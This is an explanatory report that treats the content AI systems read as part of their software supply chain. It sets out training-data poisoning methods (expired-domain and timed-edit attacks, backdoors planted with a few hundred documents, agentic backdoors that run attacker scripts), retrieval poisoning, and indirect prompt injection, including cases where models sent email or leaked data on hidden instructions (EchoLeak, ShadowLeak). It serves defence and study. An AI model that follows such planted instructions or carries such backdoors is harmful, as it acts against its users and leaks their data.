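# Treating the content an AI system reads as part of its supply chain

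## Software supply chains and the content an AI system reads

Software supply chain security is the branch of computer security that deals with the parts of a program its developers did not write. It covers which outside components the program depends on, who can change them, and what a malicious change could do. The same questions apply to the text, images and data used by systems built on large language models. A model learns from documents that strangers wrote, and once in use it reads web pages, emails, manuals and notes saved from earlier sessions. A *content source* is any place from which such material reaches a model, in training or in use. Treating content as part of the supply chain means handling each content source roughly as a careful developer handles a third-party component, by knowing that it is there, knowing who can alter it, and limiting what an alteration can cause.

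### An attack through a dependency

A *dependency* is a component made by someone else that a system needs or uses. A developer who wants an app to read barcodes usually fetches a library from a public registry rather than writing the code, using a package manager, a tool that downloads and installs components. The library usually has dependencies of its own, which programmers call transitive dependencies. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) reports that modern applications contain hundreds or thousands of dependencies, and that people other than the nominal developers wrote the vast majority of the code. An attacker who cannot break into the application can look for a weaker supplier.

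In 2018 event-stream, a JavaScript package for handling streams of data, had about two million downloads a week. Its author accepted an offer of help from a stranger who went by right9ctrl, and gave them the right to publish new versions. After a few harmless changes, right9ctrl made event-stream depend on a second package, flatmap-stream, on September 9. A new version of flatmap-stream released on October 5 contained malicious code.

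Downstream projects could receive the malicious code automatically, because event-stream accepted a range of flatmap-stream versions, many projects accepted a range of event-stream versions, and package managers installed the newest version in range. One of these projects was Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. The attacker had encrypted the payload with Copay's package description as the key, so it had no effect in other projects. Inside Copay, it looked for accounts with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and sent their private keys to an outside server. The code shipped in Copay versions 5.0.2 through 5.1.0, according to *Details about the event-stream incident* by npm, the company behind the registry. A developer exposed the attack by reporting an odd deprecation warning on October 29, and npm removed flatmap-stream almost a month later. Reviewing only the code written by Copay's developers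 would not have revealed the attack.

Several standard controls bear on a case like this, and each does a narrower job than its name suggests.

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and their relationships. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) describes it as a nested inventory, or "list of ingredients". The US cybersecurity agency CISA issued the current government guidance, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), in July 2026 with the NSA and agencies from several other countries. With an SBOM, a company could have searched for flatmap-stream on the day the news broke, but the list would not have shown that the package was malicious.

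A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. *Pinning* means fixing a dependency to one exact version, usually by its hash. A project that had pinned the older version of event-stream would have kept using it until somebody decided to upgrade. Pinning therefore gives people time to check a new version before adopting it, but it helps little if nobody does the check.

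A *signature* is a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can verify. It ties a file to a key holder but doesn't show whether the key holder is honest. The XZ Utils backdoor is the usual example. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) recounts how someone using the name Jia Tan contributed diligently to a widely used compression library for over two years, became a maintainer, and then planted a backdoor. In *XZ Utils backdoor*, Collin (2024), the library's original maintainer, confirmed that Jia Tan had created and signed the tampered releases, so their signatures were genuine.

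*Provenance* is a record of where an item came from and what was done to it. In the event-stream attack, the published package contained code that was not in the public source. According to *Supply chain threats*, part of the SLSA framework for protecting software from tampering, provenance for every dependency would have exposed either that mismatch or an improper build.

### How content reaches a model

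An AI system first takes in content during training, when developers use a very large collection of text and other data to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. Anyone who can write into that collection has some chance of affecting the resulting model. *Data poisoning* means planting or altering data so that a model or system that uses it misbehaves.

The other routes open once the model is in use. A language model takes a stretch of text, its context, and continues it. The surrounding application assembles that context anew for each request. With *retrieval*, the application fetches documents at the time of the request and places them in the model's input. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents with Sajad Homayoun as co-author, gives the usual mechanism: a retriever turns the query into a numerical representation, searches an index for the nearest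 passages, and appends those passages to the context. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a survey genre in security research.)

An *agent* is a system in which the model also chooses actions. It plans a step, calls a tool such as a browser or a command line, reads the result, and plans again. Each result is new content, often written by someone the user has never heard of. Agents also read instruction files. A *skill* is an installable package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to do a task. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that if a skill's main file documents a risky installation command, the agent may issue that command itself, even though nothing runs the installer automatically. Agents may also read *memory*, which is notes that the system saves in one session and puts back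 into the context in another.

An AI agent's models, plugins, retrieval indexes and prompt templates rarely all come from one provider, and each may be updated on its own schedule. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) warns that a compromise at any of these providers can affect what the agent does.

In security engineering, a *trust boundary* is a line where material passes from a less trusted party into a more trusted part of the system, and where a check therefore belongs. Dehghantanha places one such boundary between outside content and the model's context. Web pages, uploaded documents and emails cross it and should be treated as hostile, while a vetted collection with access controls initially warrants less suspicion. Problems with this boundary arise once the text has entered the context.

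### Data that a model takes for an instruction

Suppose a company sets up a language model as an email assistant. Its instructions allow it to summarise emails, and to send them when the user asks, but never to answer requests inside an email. The user asks for a summary of some emails, including one from a colleague named Daniel, who is planning a team-building event and would like a reply with the subject "Confirm". Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) tested this case in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* on a model from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, and the model called the function for sending email and confirmed. Daniel meant no harm, but the model carried out his request without the approval of the person he was writing to.

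A properly written database query does not have this weakness. With a parameterised query, the database engine receives the command and the user's data separately and cannot run the data as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models have no such separation. A model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the sequence of tokens before it. Developers can label some of the text as data and train the model to respect the label, but the underlying mechanism still does not distinguish data from instructions.

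Zverev and colleagues tested how often models follow requests that appear in the data they are given to process, using 9,160 items built around harmless stray requests. In one item, the model has to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the paragraph ends with a request to say what a group of crows is called. If the output contains the word "murder", the model has answered the request instead of analysing it. The score is based only on cases where the model produces the telltale word when the request is among its instructions. It is the share of those cases in which the model leaves the word out when the same request is in the data. No model they tested scored high.

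*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on newer models with messier material, such as an incident report followed by colleagues' comments, one of which asks for lines of at most 15 characters. Each text held three such distractions, and a model passed only if it did the task and ignored all three. The leading commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, did better than most, but none was fully robust. Within the open Qwen3 family, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, the average pass rate fell from about 66% for the smallest model to about 38% for the largest. Turning reasoning on helped the largest models, and extra training raised one 8-billion-parameter model's pass rate from 54% to 66% when the task and text came in a single message.

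A model often receives no sign of where one author's text ends and another's begins. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) asked 20 models to edit a pasted text followed on the next line by a casual remark from the user. Every model sometimes worked the remark into the edited text. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 19% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 29% and GPT-5.6-sol 32%. Putting markers around the pasted text cut those rates to 2%, 3% and about 12%, and adding an explicit instruction to leave out everything outside the markers brought all three to zero.

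That last figure is encouraging, but it comes from favourable conditions. The software has to be able to tell where the pasted text ends, and the remark contained no request. An attacker would include one and could keep rewording it to get past any filter that looks for known phrases. Parameterised queries let developers close this hole completely in databases, but David C thinks it very possible that they will never be able to do so in AI models, because the model itself does not separate data from instructions. *Indirect prompt injection* is the technique of placing instructions, which a model may then follow, in content it reads on another person's behalf, and Daniel's email was an accidental case of it.

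### Dependencies that arrive during use

If text can steer a system in this way, it does some of what code does in ordinary software, so it makes sense to count it as a dependency. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) do so explicitly in *SoK*, a survey of what they call the agentic runtime supply chain. They compare dependencies that developers settle before release with those a system picks up while running. When a conventional program imports a numerical library, the name resolves to a specific file and hash before deployment. An agent has dependencies of that sort too, but it also assembles much of its working material at runtime, based on what looks relevant to the task.

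Their running example is an agent that books business travel. The user wants a flight to a conference in Berlin and a hotel nearby. The agent searches the web and finds a blog post claiming that a certain hotel gives a corporate discount through an outside booking service. The agent then downloads and runs a code library that the post suggests. The post and the library both affected what the agent did, though neither appeared on any list when the company deployed it.

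Ordinary software supply chains are a little less controlled than the survey suggests. Yang and colleagues describe a static chain with verified vendors and a finite list of components that somebody can check in advance. Copay's chain in 2018 included a volunteer who had handed a package to a stranger, and the version range let the package manager select the malicious release without any human decision. But once Copay's developers had built a release, its files were fixed, and anyone with a copy could list them. The travel agent's inputs are not fixed before it starts work. Its developers can say in advance that it will read search results, but not which pages it will read or what those pages will contain that day.

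Conventional software dependencies run one way, from supplier to user. The content an AI agent reads, by contrast, can circulate, because an agent can post to a wiki or send an email that it or another agent later reads.

Developers list ordinary software's dependencies before release, but an AI system also reads content while in use, and that content can steer it. The central claim is therefore that anyone who can write that content is acting as a supplier, even if they have no contract and the system's owner doesn't know they exist. The blogger is a supplier in the same sense as the maintainer of event-stream, who had no contract with Copay either. Copay was exposed to right9ctrl because right9ctrl could change something it would take in, and the blogger can do the same to an AI system.

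### The attacker as supplier

A *threat model* is a description of the attackers a system must withstand, what they can and cannot do, and what they want. Yang and colleagues consider an attacker they call a "runtime supplier", who changes only the environment the agent will look at, by placing material on wikis, forums, code repositories or tool registries. This attacker does not touch the model's weights, the developer's instructions or the servers. The material has no effect until an agent fetches it.

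The study of agent skills uses a similar threat model, in which the attacker controls only outside content such as a web page, a document or an email. The user and the skill's developer are both honest, but the developer has accidentally left a flaw in the skill. In one attack, the hostile text is a fragment of shell code in a field meant for a destination. The agent copies the field into the command that starts the skill, and the attacker's code runs on the user's machine with the user's permissions. This attack depends on both a content source and a conventional software flaw, so an inventory that covered only one would miss part of the attack path.

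Dehghantanha distinguishes the "malicious content provider", who might own a website or a PDF, from the "supply-chain attacker", who tampers with a plugin, a package or a stored model. The distinction is useful in practice because a company selects its plugins and can vet them beforehand, but can hardly vet every page on the web. Still, it is a weak reason to leave web pages out of the inventory. The same questions about access and consequences apply to both attackers, and a web page may well be easier to change than a plugin.

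Such a supplier might want to feed the system false information, give it hostile instructions, or make a lasting change to the model or its memory. The travel agent can illustrate all three.

In the case of false information, the blog advertises a discount that does not exist, and the agent books the wrong hotel because it relied on the post. The post contains no instructions, so even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would make this mistake, as a human assistant might. The defence has to come from better sources or from checking one source against another.

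Hostile instructions exploit the confusion that Daniel's email revealed. The post might tell the agent to forward the traveller's passport details or install a particular library. The attacker is then using the agent's authority, so the possible damage depends mostly on what the agent has permission to do. An assistant that can only write summaries will produce a bad summary, but one that can send email, pay money or run code can do considerably more harm.

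A lasting change persists after the session in which it began. Suppose the travel agent keeps notes, and the post leads it to record that company policy requires booking through a certain site. The note may return to the context on every later trip, even after the post is gone. Poisoned training data and planted documents in a company's search index persist in a similar way. The categories overlap here, since the note could as easily contain a false price as a standing order, but recovering from a lasting change takes more than removing the original source. In November 2018, after npm had deleted flatmap-stream from its registry, Copay's users still had versions of the wallet on their devices that contained the malicious code.

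## Content that enters through training data

Training is the slowest way for content to enter an AI system and the hardest to reverse. Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, most of it copied from the public web. In post-training, developers use a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples to turn the model into an assistant or an agent. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a small dataset, and many organisations that cannot afford pretraining do it themselves.

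### From a web page to a released model

Suppose a stranger comments on a hobbyist's car blog that Citroen makes better cars than Renault. The page may pass through several parties and end up in the training data of a model that neither the blogger nor the commenter has heard of.

| Step | What happens to the page | Who can change what the model gets |
|---|---|---|
| Web publication | The blog serves the post and its comments | The blogger, anyone who can comment, and whoever buys the domain if the blogger lets it lapse |
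| Crawling | A program saves the page, and another extracts plain text from it | The crawler's operator |
| Filtering | Programs discard pages that look like spam or poor writing, and sometimes rewrite the rest | The dataset's makers |
| Dataset publication | The makers release the text itself, or only a list of web addresses | The makers and, for a list, whoever controls each address on the day of download |
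| Training | The developer cleans, labels and mixes datasets, then trains on them | The developer's staff and contractors |
| Release | The developer publishes the weights or sells access to the model | Anyone who can replace the model files, though the text itself is now beyond editing |

*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), calls training datasets a new class of dependency. It notes that a developer who removes duplicates, fills in missing fields or changes labels ends up with a different dataset from the one they took in. A developer therefore needs to record both the data's origin and its *lineage*, meaning every transformation before training.

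In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to estimate how likely a stranger's comment on a web page is to reach a model's training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies and ran the pages through text extraction and the published filters for Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. Multiplying the three figures suggests that planted comments could get through on about 0.13% of all crawled pages. That share is small but not negligible, since Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

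The filters score whole pages, so a planted comment can pass if it appears on the same page as a decent article. Attackers could not use advertisements, because ad content does not appear in the extracted text. These numbers come from one pipeline, and the large AI companies may crawl and filter differently.

### Expired domains and timed edits

An attacker who posts comments can't be sure that a crawler will collect them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to remove most of that uncertainty.

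The first attack exploits datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. Large image collections often work this way because storing and redistributing billions of pictures is expensive and legally awkward. The publisher records an address and a caption for each picture, and users download the pictures later. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone can buy them and serve different pictures from the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues called this *split-view poisoning* because the publisher and the user see different content. They calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each of ten datasets. To check that people were still downloading the collections, they bought some of the domains, served no images from them, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

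LAION-400M contains about 400 million images, so 0.01% of it is roughly 40,000 images. In a local simulation, replacing only 1,000 made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. The attacker needs images whose captions suit the purpose, and Carlini and colleagues allowed a budget of $1,000 for this test.

The second attack, *frontrunning poisoning*, targets sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's volunteers revert much vandalism within minutes, but AI developers train on periodic snapshots rather than the live site. The English snapshot began on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could make an edit shortly before an article was copied. Even if a volunteer reverted the edit minutes later, the snapshot would keep it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles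 this way, and into a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. They made no edits, and they thought bans and rate limits would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the problem, six of the ten datasets began publishing cryptographic hashes of their images, and the most popular download tool added an option to check them, though this check also rejects images that have only been resized. Three comparable datasets released after the paper first circulated had no hashes. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the snapshot problem. Carlini and colleagues found no signs that anyone had used the expired-domain attack on the two datasets they checked.

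### A fixed number of documents

These attacks show that an outsider can get material into a corpus, but not how much material it takes to affect a model. Earlier work on pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that share is an enormous amount of text, so the danger seemed to shrink as models grew.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. The documents were meant to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Here, the model was to write gibberish after a particular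 string and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table compares that amount with a threshold of 0.1%, using the study's usual ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter.

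| Model size | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

A threat model for this backdoor is better based on whether somebody could place a few hundred documents in the sources the developer crawls than on the percentage of the training data they could poison. The number of documents an attacker needs stays about the same as the corpus grows, and a bigger corpus also draws on more websites, which gives the attacker more places to post. A threat modeller who works with the percentage would wrongly conclude that the largest model is some 22 times harder to poison than the smallest, and might wrongly dismiss an attacker who can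 place only a thousand documents.

By Graf and colleagues' figures, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned pages into a corpus, or about 6,300 if they skipped pages without comments. The two studies do not match perfectly, however. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues used. The gibberish attack also disappeared when Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite the corpus, as some developers now do, though about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived.

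### What the later experiments change

Souly and colleagues' backdoors made models produce gibberish or, in a smaller experiment, switch from English to German. They did not show that 250 documents would suffice for anything more complicated, or that the gibberish backdoor would survive post-training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch.

Two studies from 2026 tested whether poisoning survives post-training and got different results. In one, Graf and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training tokens to make models prefer one brand over another. Before post-training, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, chose the attacker's brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After post-training, the difference was under 3 points, and the effect faded more in larger models than in smaller ones.

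Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor planted through pretraining data can survive later training. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus and then used clean data to turn the model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's script. With a trigger that can occur naturally on the victim's machine, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. With a trigger that the attacker has to plant in the agent's input, the rate was only 10.5% even for the largest model. Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the backdoor.

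The difference between the two studies may lie in what the attackers planted. Clean post-training covers many ordinary questions and may well remove a mild bias, but it contains little that would contradict a specific link between a rare trigger and a command. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Hu and colleagues' results also show why 250 documents should not become a new safety threshold. Their 0.1% poisoning rate amounts to roughly 500,000 documents. When they used only 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number Souly and colleagues needed, the planted trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. That might be enough for an attacker who can reach thousands of machines, but it is far from reliable control. All their models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of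 their share of the training data.

A threat model needs a count for hidden triggers, but a percentage remains the right measure for damage to a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted increasing shares of a corpus and found that the model's loss of quality in predicting clean text grew approximately as a power of the poisoned share.

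### Fine-tuning data

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own support tickets is much better able to check training data than one that downloads a finished model. It chooses the examples, knows who wrote most of them, and may have few enough for people to read a good part of them. It is also now the builder, so nobody else will check the examples for it. They may come from customers, contractors, public datasets or another model's output, and each of these is a separate content source.

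Adding clean data to a poisoned source doesn't make it safe. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden tool calls, reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even where 750 made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near that boundary, the result depended on the random seed, and the training loss, the usual measure of training progress, gave no warning of a backdoor.

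Adding clean data can even make matters worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users, the new copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

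Their explanation is that in the poisoned lists the name and the number task always occur together, so training has no reason to credit the name with the German. Clean lists show the task without the name, and that settles the matter. A simple regression model captures the idea. If p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of closely matching clean ones, the share of the trait that the trigger brings out is

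L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + n)),

where a and c represent how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the name. With their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean ones raises it to 0.76.

In this setting, the effect needed about 500 poisoned examples, weakened again when the poison became extremely sparse, and did not appear with unrelated clean data. The experiments used small models and purpose-built data. Still, they undermine a natural way of vetting a supplier, which is to fine-tune a test model on that supplier's examples alone and see whether it misbehaves. The German lists would have passed both this test and a careful human review.

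An organisation should therefore test the model after training it on the complete mixture, and record which supplier each example came from. Fine-tuning usually takes little enough compute that the organisation can repeat it without one supplier's data and compare the results, though the comparison can miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody tries. Clarke and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, removing features that reveal an example's source, such as a distinctive template, before mixing datasets.

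### Why deleting the document does not repair the model

Suppose the blogger deletes the comment about Citroen and the makers of the dataset remove the page. This may help future models, but it doesn't change a model that has already trained on the page. Each training document slightly adjusts many of the model's weights, and later documents adjust them again, so the weights contain no separate entry for the page that could be deleted. With a malicious software package, a developer can remove the dependency and rebuild the program, often within minutes. The equivalent for a language model is to retrain it without the poisoned page, which for a large pretrained model means repeating the most expensive step in its production.

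Even retraining a model without the poisoned data works only if defenders have found all of it. Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that defenders often identify only part of the poisoned data, and that the rest can plant the same trigger in the new model.

Researchers have looked for repairs that take less computation than retraining, an approach called *machine unlearning*. *Position* (2026), a paper that objects to loose use of the term, takes retraining without the poisoned data as the standard unlearning has to match. It cites a 2025 evaluation by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which existing methods often failed to remove the planted behaviour, even though they were given the exact set of poisoned examples.

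Repairs aimed at the behaviour look more promising. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), 20 training steps on a specially built dataset were largely enough to suppress a known trigger. Defenders usually don't know the trigger, so the study also examines whether removing one backdoor affects others. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method that edits the weights so that the model's internal activity no longer distinguishes prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Both approaches change the model but not its original training data, and both require someone to suspect a backdoor first.

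### Official advice on web-scale and third-party data

Because repair is so uncertain, most official advice covers what to do before training. In May 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on AI data security with five partners, including the NSA, CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The guidance draws heavily on the work of Carlini and colleagues and divides web-scale data into three kinds.

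For curated lists of web addresses, such as the LAION collections, the agencies want publishers to attach a hash to every item and to download the material again periodically to check for changes. They want users to discard anything that fails the hash check. For snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, they advise publishers to copy pages in random order, or to freeze the text long enough for editors to review it before release. They advise users to accept only snapshots that a trusted party has verified.

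General web crawls are harder to check because there is no trusted original to compare a page with. The agencies suggest relying on agreement between sources, for instance by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. They advise organisations without the resources to check such data not to use it for now. This is sound advice for a company assembling its own training set, but few companies can follow it fully, because the models they build on were probably trained on web crawls too.

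A threat model shouldn't count adding clean data as a defence against backdoors, though it may still be worthwhile for other reasons. The agencies propose adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples when those are few, and they note that this cannot help a model after training. The fixed-count results, which came out five months later, suggest that outnumbering the poisoned examples often does little, and the German lists show that it can backfire.

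For third-party datasets and models, the agencies recommend asking the provider to certify formally that the data contains no *known* compromised material. A provider could honestly sign this even if its corpus held 250 compromised documents it hadn't discovered. The guidance also encourages buyers to ask how the provider filters its data and what evidence it has that the filters work, which tells them more than the certificate does. Buyers still cannot search the corpus themselves. Hu and colleagues conclude that checking an agent's actions before they run is the more practical defence, because nobody can guarantee clean pretraining data.

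## Documents, web pages and memories read during use

A poisoned web page may take months to reach a model through training, but an AI system that fetches the page to answer a question reads it within seconds. Deleting the page usually ends its effect on such a system just as quickly, unless the system has saved some of the content in memory.

### From a document to the model's input

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that answers questions from a wiki, product manuals and old emails. An attacker wants everyone who asks how to reset a password to receive a phone number the attacker controls. The text the attacker plants in these sources has to get through five steps.

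First, the application collects documents, so the attacker must get text into something it collects. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, list several ways to do this: editing Wikipedia, posting fake news, hosting a website or, for a private collection, having an insider add the text. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering with the help of retrieval.)

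Next, the application splits long documents into passages, and the attacker doesn't control where the cuts fall. If the false phone number lands in one passage and the words about passwords in another, neither passage is much use to the attacker. *Confundo* (2026) reports that this kind of preprocessing can break up planted text, and that earlier attacks worked only when it had no effect, for instance because the documents were short.

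The third step is indexing. A model called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. The attacker needs a passage whose vector is close to those of the questions staff will ask.

When a question arrives, the application selects passages for it. It scores each text T against the question Q as

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

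where f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and texts and Sim measures how similar two vectors are. It keeps the k texts with the highest scores, and the planted passage has to be among them. Some applications add a *reranker*, a second model that reads the question and each candidate together and reorders the list. Others mix vector search with keyword search. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested an attack that needed the retriever to return its planted documents together. This happened 38% of the time with pure vector search and never with any of three mixed settings.

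Finally, the application places the selected passages in the model's input, next to the question. For the attack to work, the model must then answer with the attacker's phone number rather than any genuine one in the same input.

### The two conditions for a successful attack

Zou and colleagues identify two conditions for the attack to succeed. The *retrieval condition* is that the retriever selects the planted text for the target question. The *generation condition* is that the model gives the attacker's answer when it has that text as context. These conditions can conflict because the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer.

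The attack text is the target question, copied word for word, followed by a passage of about 30 words that a language model wrote to support the false answer. To make a system name Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI, the researchers used a short, invented news item about him leaving Apple for the job. This version of the attack needs no access to the document collection, the retriever or the model that answers.

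They planted five texts for each target question and had the system retrieve five. With PaLM 2, a Google model, it gave the false answer at these rates, measured on 100 questions per collection:

| Collection | Texts in the collection | Planted texts per question | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (from Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 5 | 97% |
| HotpotQA (from Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 5 | 99% |
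| MS-MARCO (from web documents) | 8,841,823 | 5 | 91% |

Planting either the question or the supporting passage alone worked less well than planting both together. On Natural Questions, the question alone filled all five places in the model's context but produced the false answer 3% of the time. The supporting passage alone filled about half the places and produced the false answer 69% of the time.

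Secondary accounts of this experiment can mislead. In their survey of the runtime supply chain, Yang and colleagues report a 70% success rate from poisoning 0.1% of the collection. For Natural Questions, 0.1% would be about 2,700 texts, more than 500 times the five that Zou and colleagues planted for each question. As with training data, the number of poisoned texts describes the attacker's task better than the percentage.

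### Later tests of retrieval attacks

The original success rates come from conditions that favoured the attacker, who knew the exact wording of each question. With five planted texts and only five texts retrieved, the model often received no genuine source. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. It proposes CorruptRAG, an attack that needs only one planted text per question.

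A reranker weakens both attacks. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, tested them on Natural Questions with Llama3-8B, a small open model. Adding a reranker cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 72.6% to 34.8%, of one version of CorruptRAG from 85.8% to 3.0%, and of another from 85.0% to 27.2%. The reranker was trained only on ordinary documents, without examples of attacks. Part of the protection came from how the system attached the user's question to every candidate before reranking, so a planted text gained nothing by containing a copy of it.

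The study's own attack uses planted text in a style that rerankers score highly, with the answer first and an encyclopedic tone, and then changes about 1% of the characters to raise its rank. The attack still worked with a single document. The strongest version assumes that the attacker has a copy of the reranker, which is plausible because many rerankers are public.

Getting a text retrieved more often doesn't guarantee more false answers. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), another test with one planted document, older attacks often placed their texts higher in the results, but the new attack changed the answer more often in most settings. Success also depends on the model that writes the answer. *Semantic Chameleon* ran 15 attack scenarios against five models, and the success rate ranged from 46.7% for GPT-5.3 to 93.3% for Llama 4, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 60%.

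All these rates depend on what counts as a success. Zou and colleagues counted any response that contained the false answer, but a response can mention a false claim without endorsing it. When people checked the GPT-4 responses on Natural Questions, the rate dropped from 97% to 92%. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared responses to the same questions with and without poisoning, and with and without a defence. Some defences stopped attacks on certain questions but introduced the attacker's answer on others, which a single success rate doesn't show. Anyone choosing a defence based on a published rate should therefore ask for the results on each question, including results on clean documents.

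### Channels that outsiders can write to

An internal wiki at least has a list of people who can edit it, but many other sources exist so that strangers can put text in them. Anyone can publish a page that a search engine may return. Anyone who knows an email address can write to it, and the sender of a calendar invitation chooses its title and description. Companies ask the public to submit support tickets. A company cannot close these channels to strangers without defeating their purpose.

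A web page can also have several authors. Anthropic counts every embedded document, advertisement and dynamically loaded script as a possible way for hostile instructions to reach a browser agent. Text extraction removed advertisements in the training pipeline that Graf and colleagues studied, but an agent looking at the live page may still read them.

Connecting an assistant to several of these sources increases the risk, because text from a stranger can end up in the same context as confidential material. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an attack may not require any direct input from the user.

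Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs found a vulnerability, called EchoLeak, that let an outsider send an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. Copilot could later retrieve that email as context, follow the instructions, gather other data it had access to, and include the data in a request that the attacker could observe. The employee did not have to click anything. The attack also got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, according to *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw.

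Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and the researchers published their findings on June 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. The paper also describes a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in which hidden instructions in an email could make ChatGPT's research agent send private data from a connected Gmail account to an outside address. The request left from the service's servers, so security software on the user's computer or company network could miss it. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in August 2025.

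### Hostile instructions on the public web

Both of those cases came from researchers, so they don't show how often real attackers try this. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) reports a search of Common Crawl, a web archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages.

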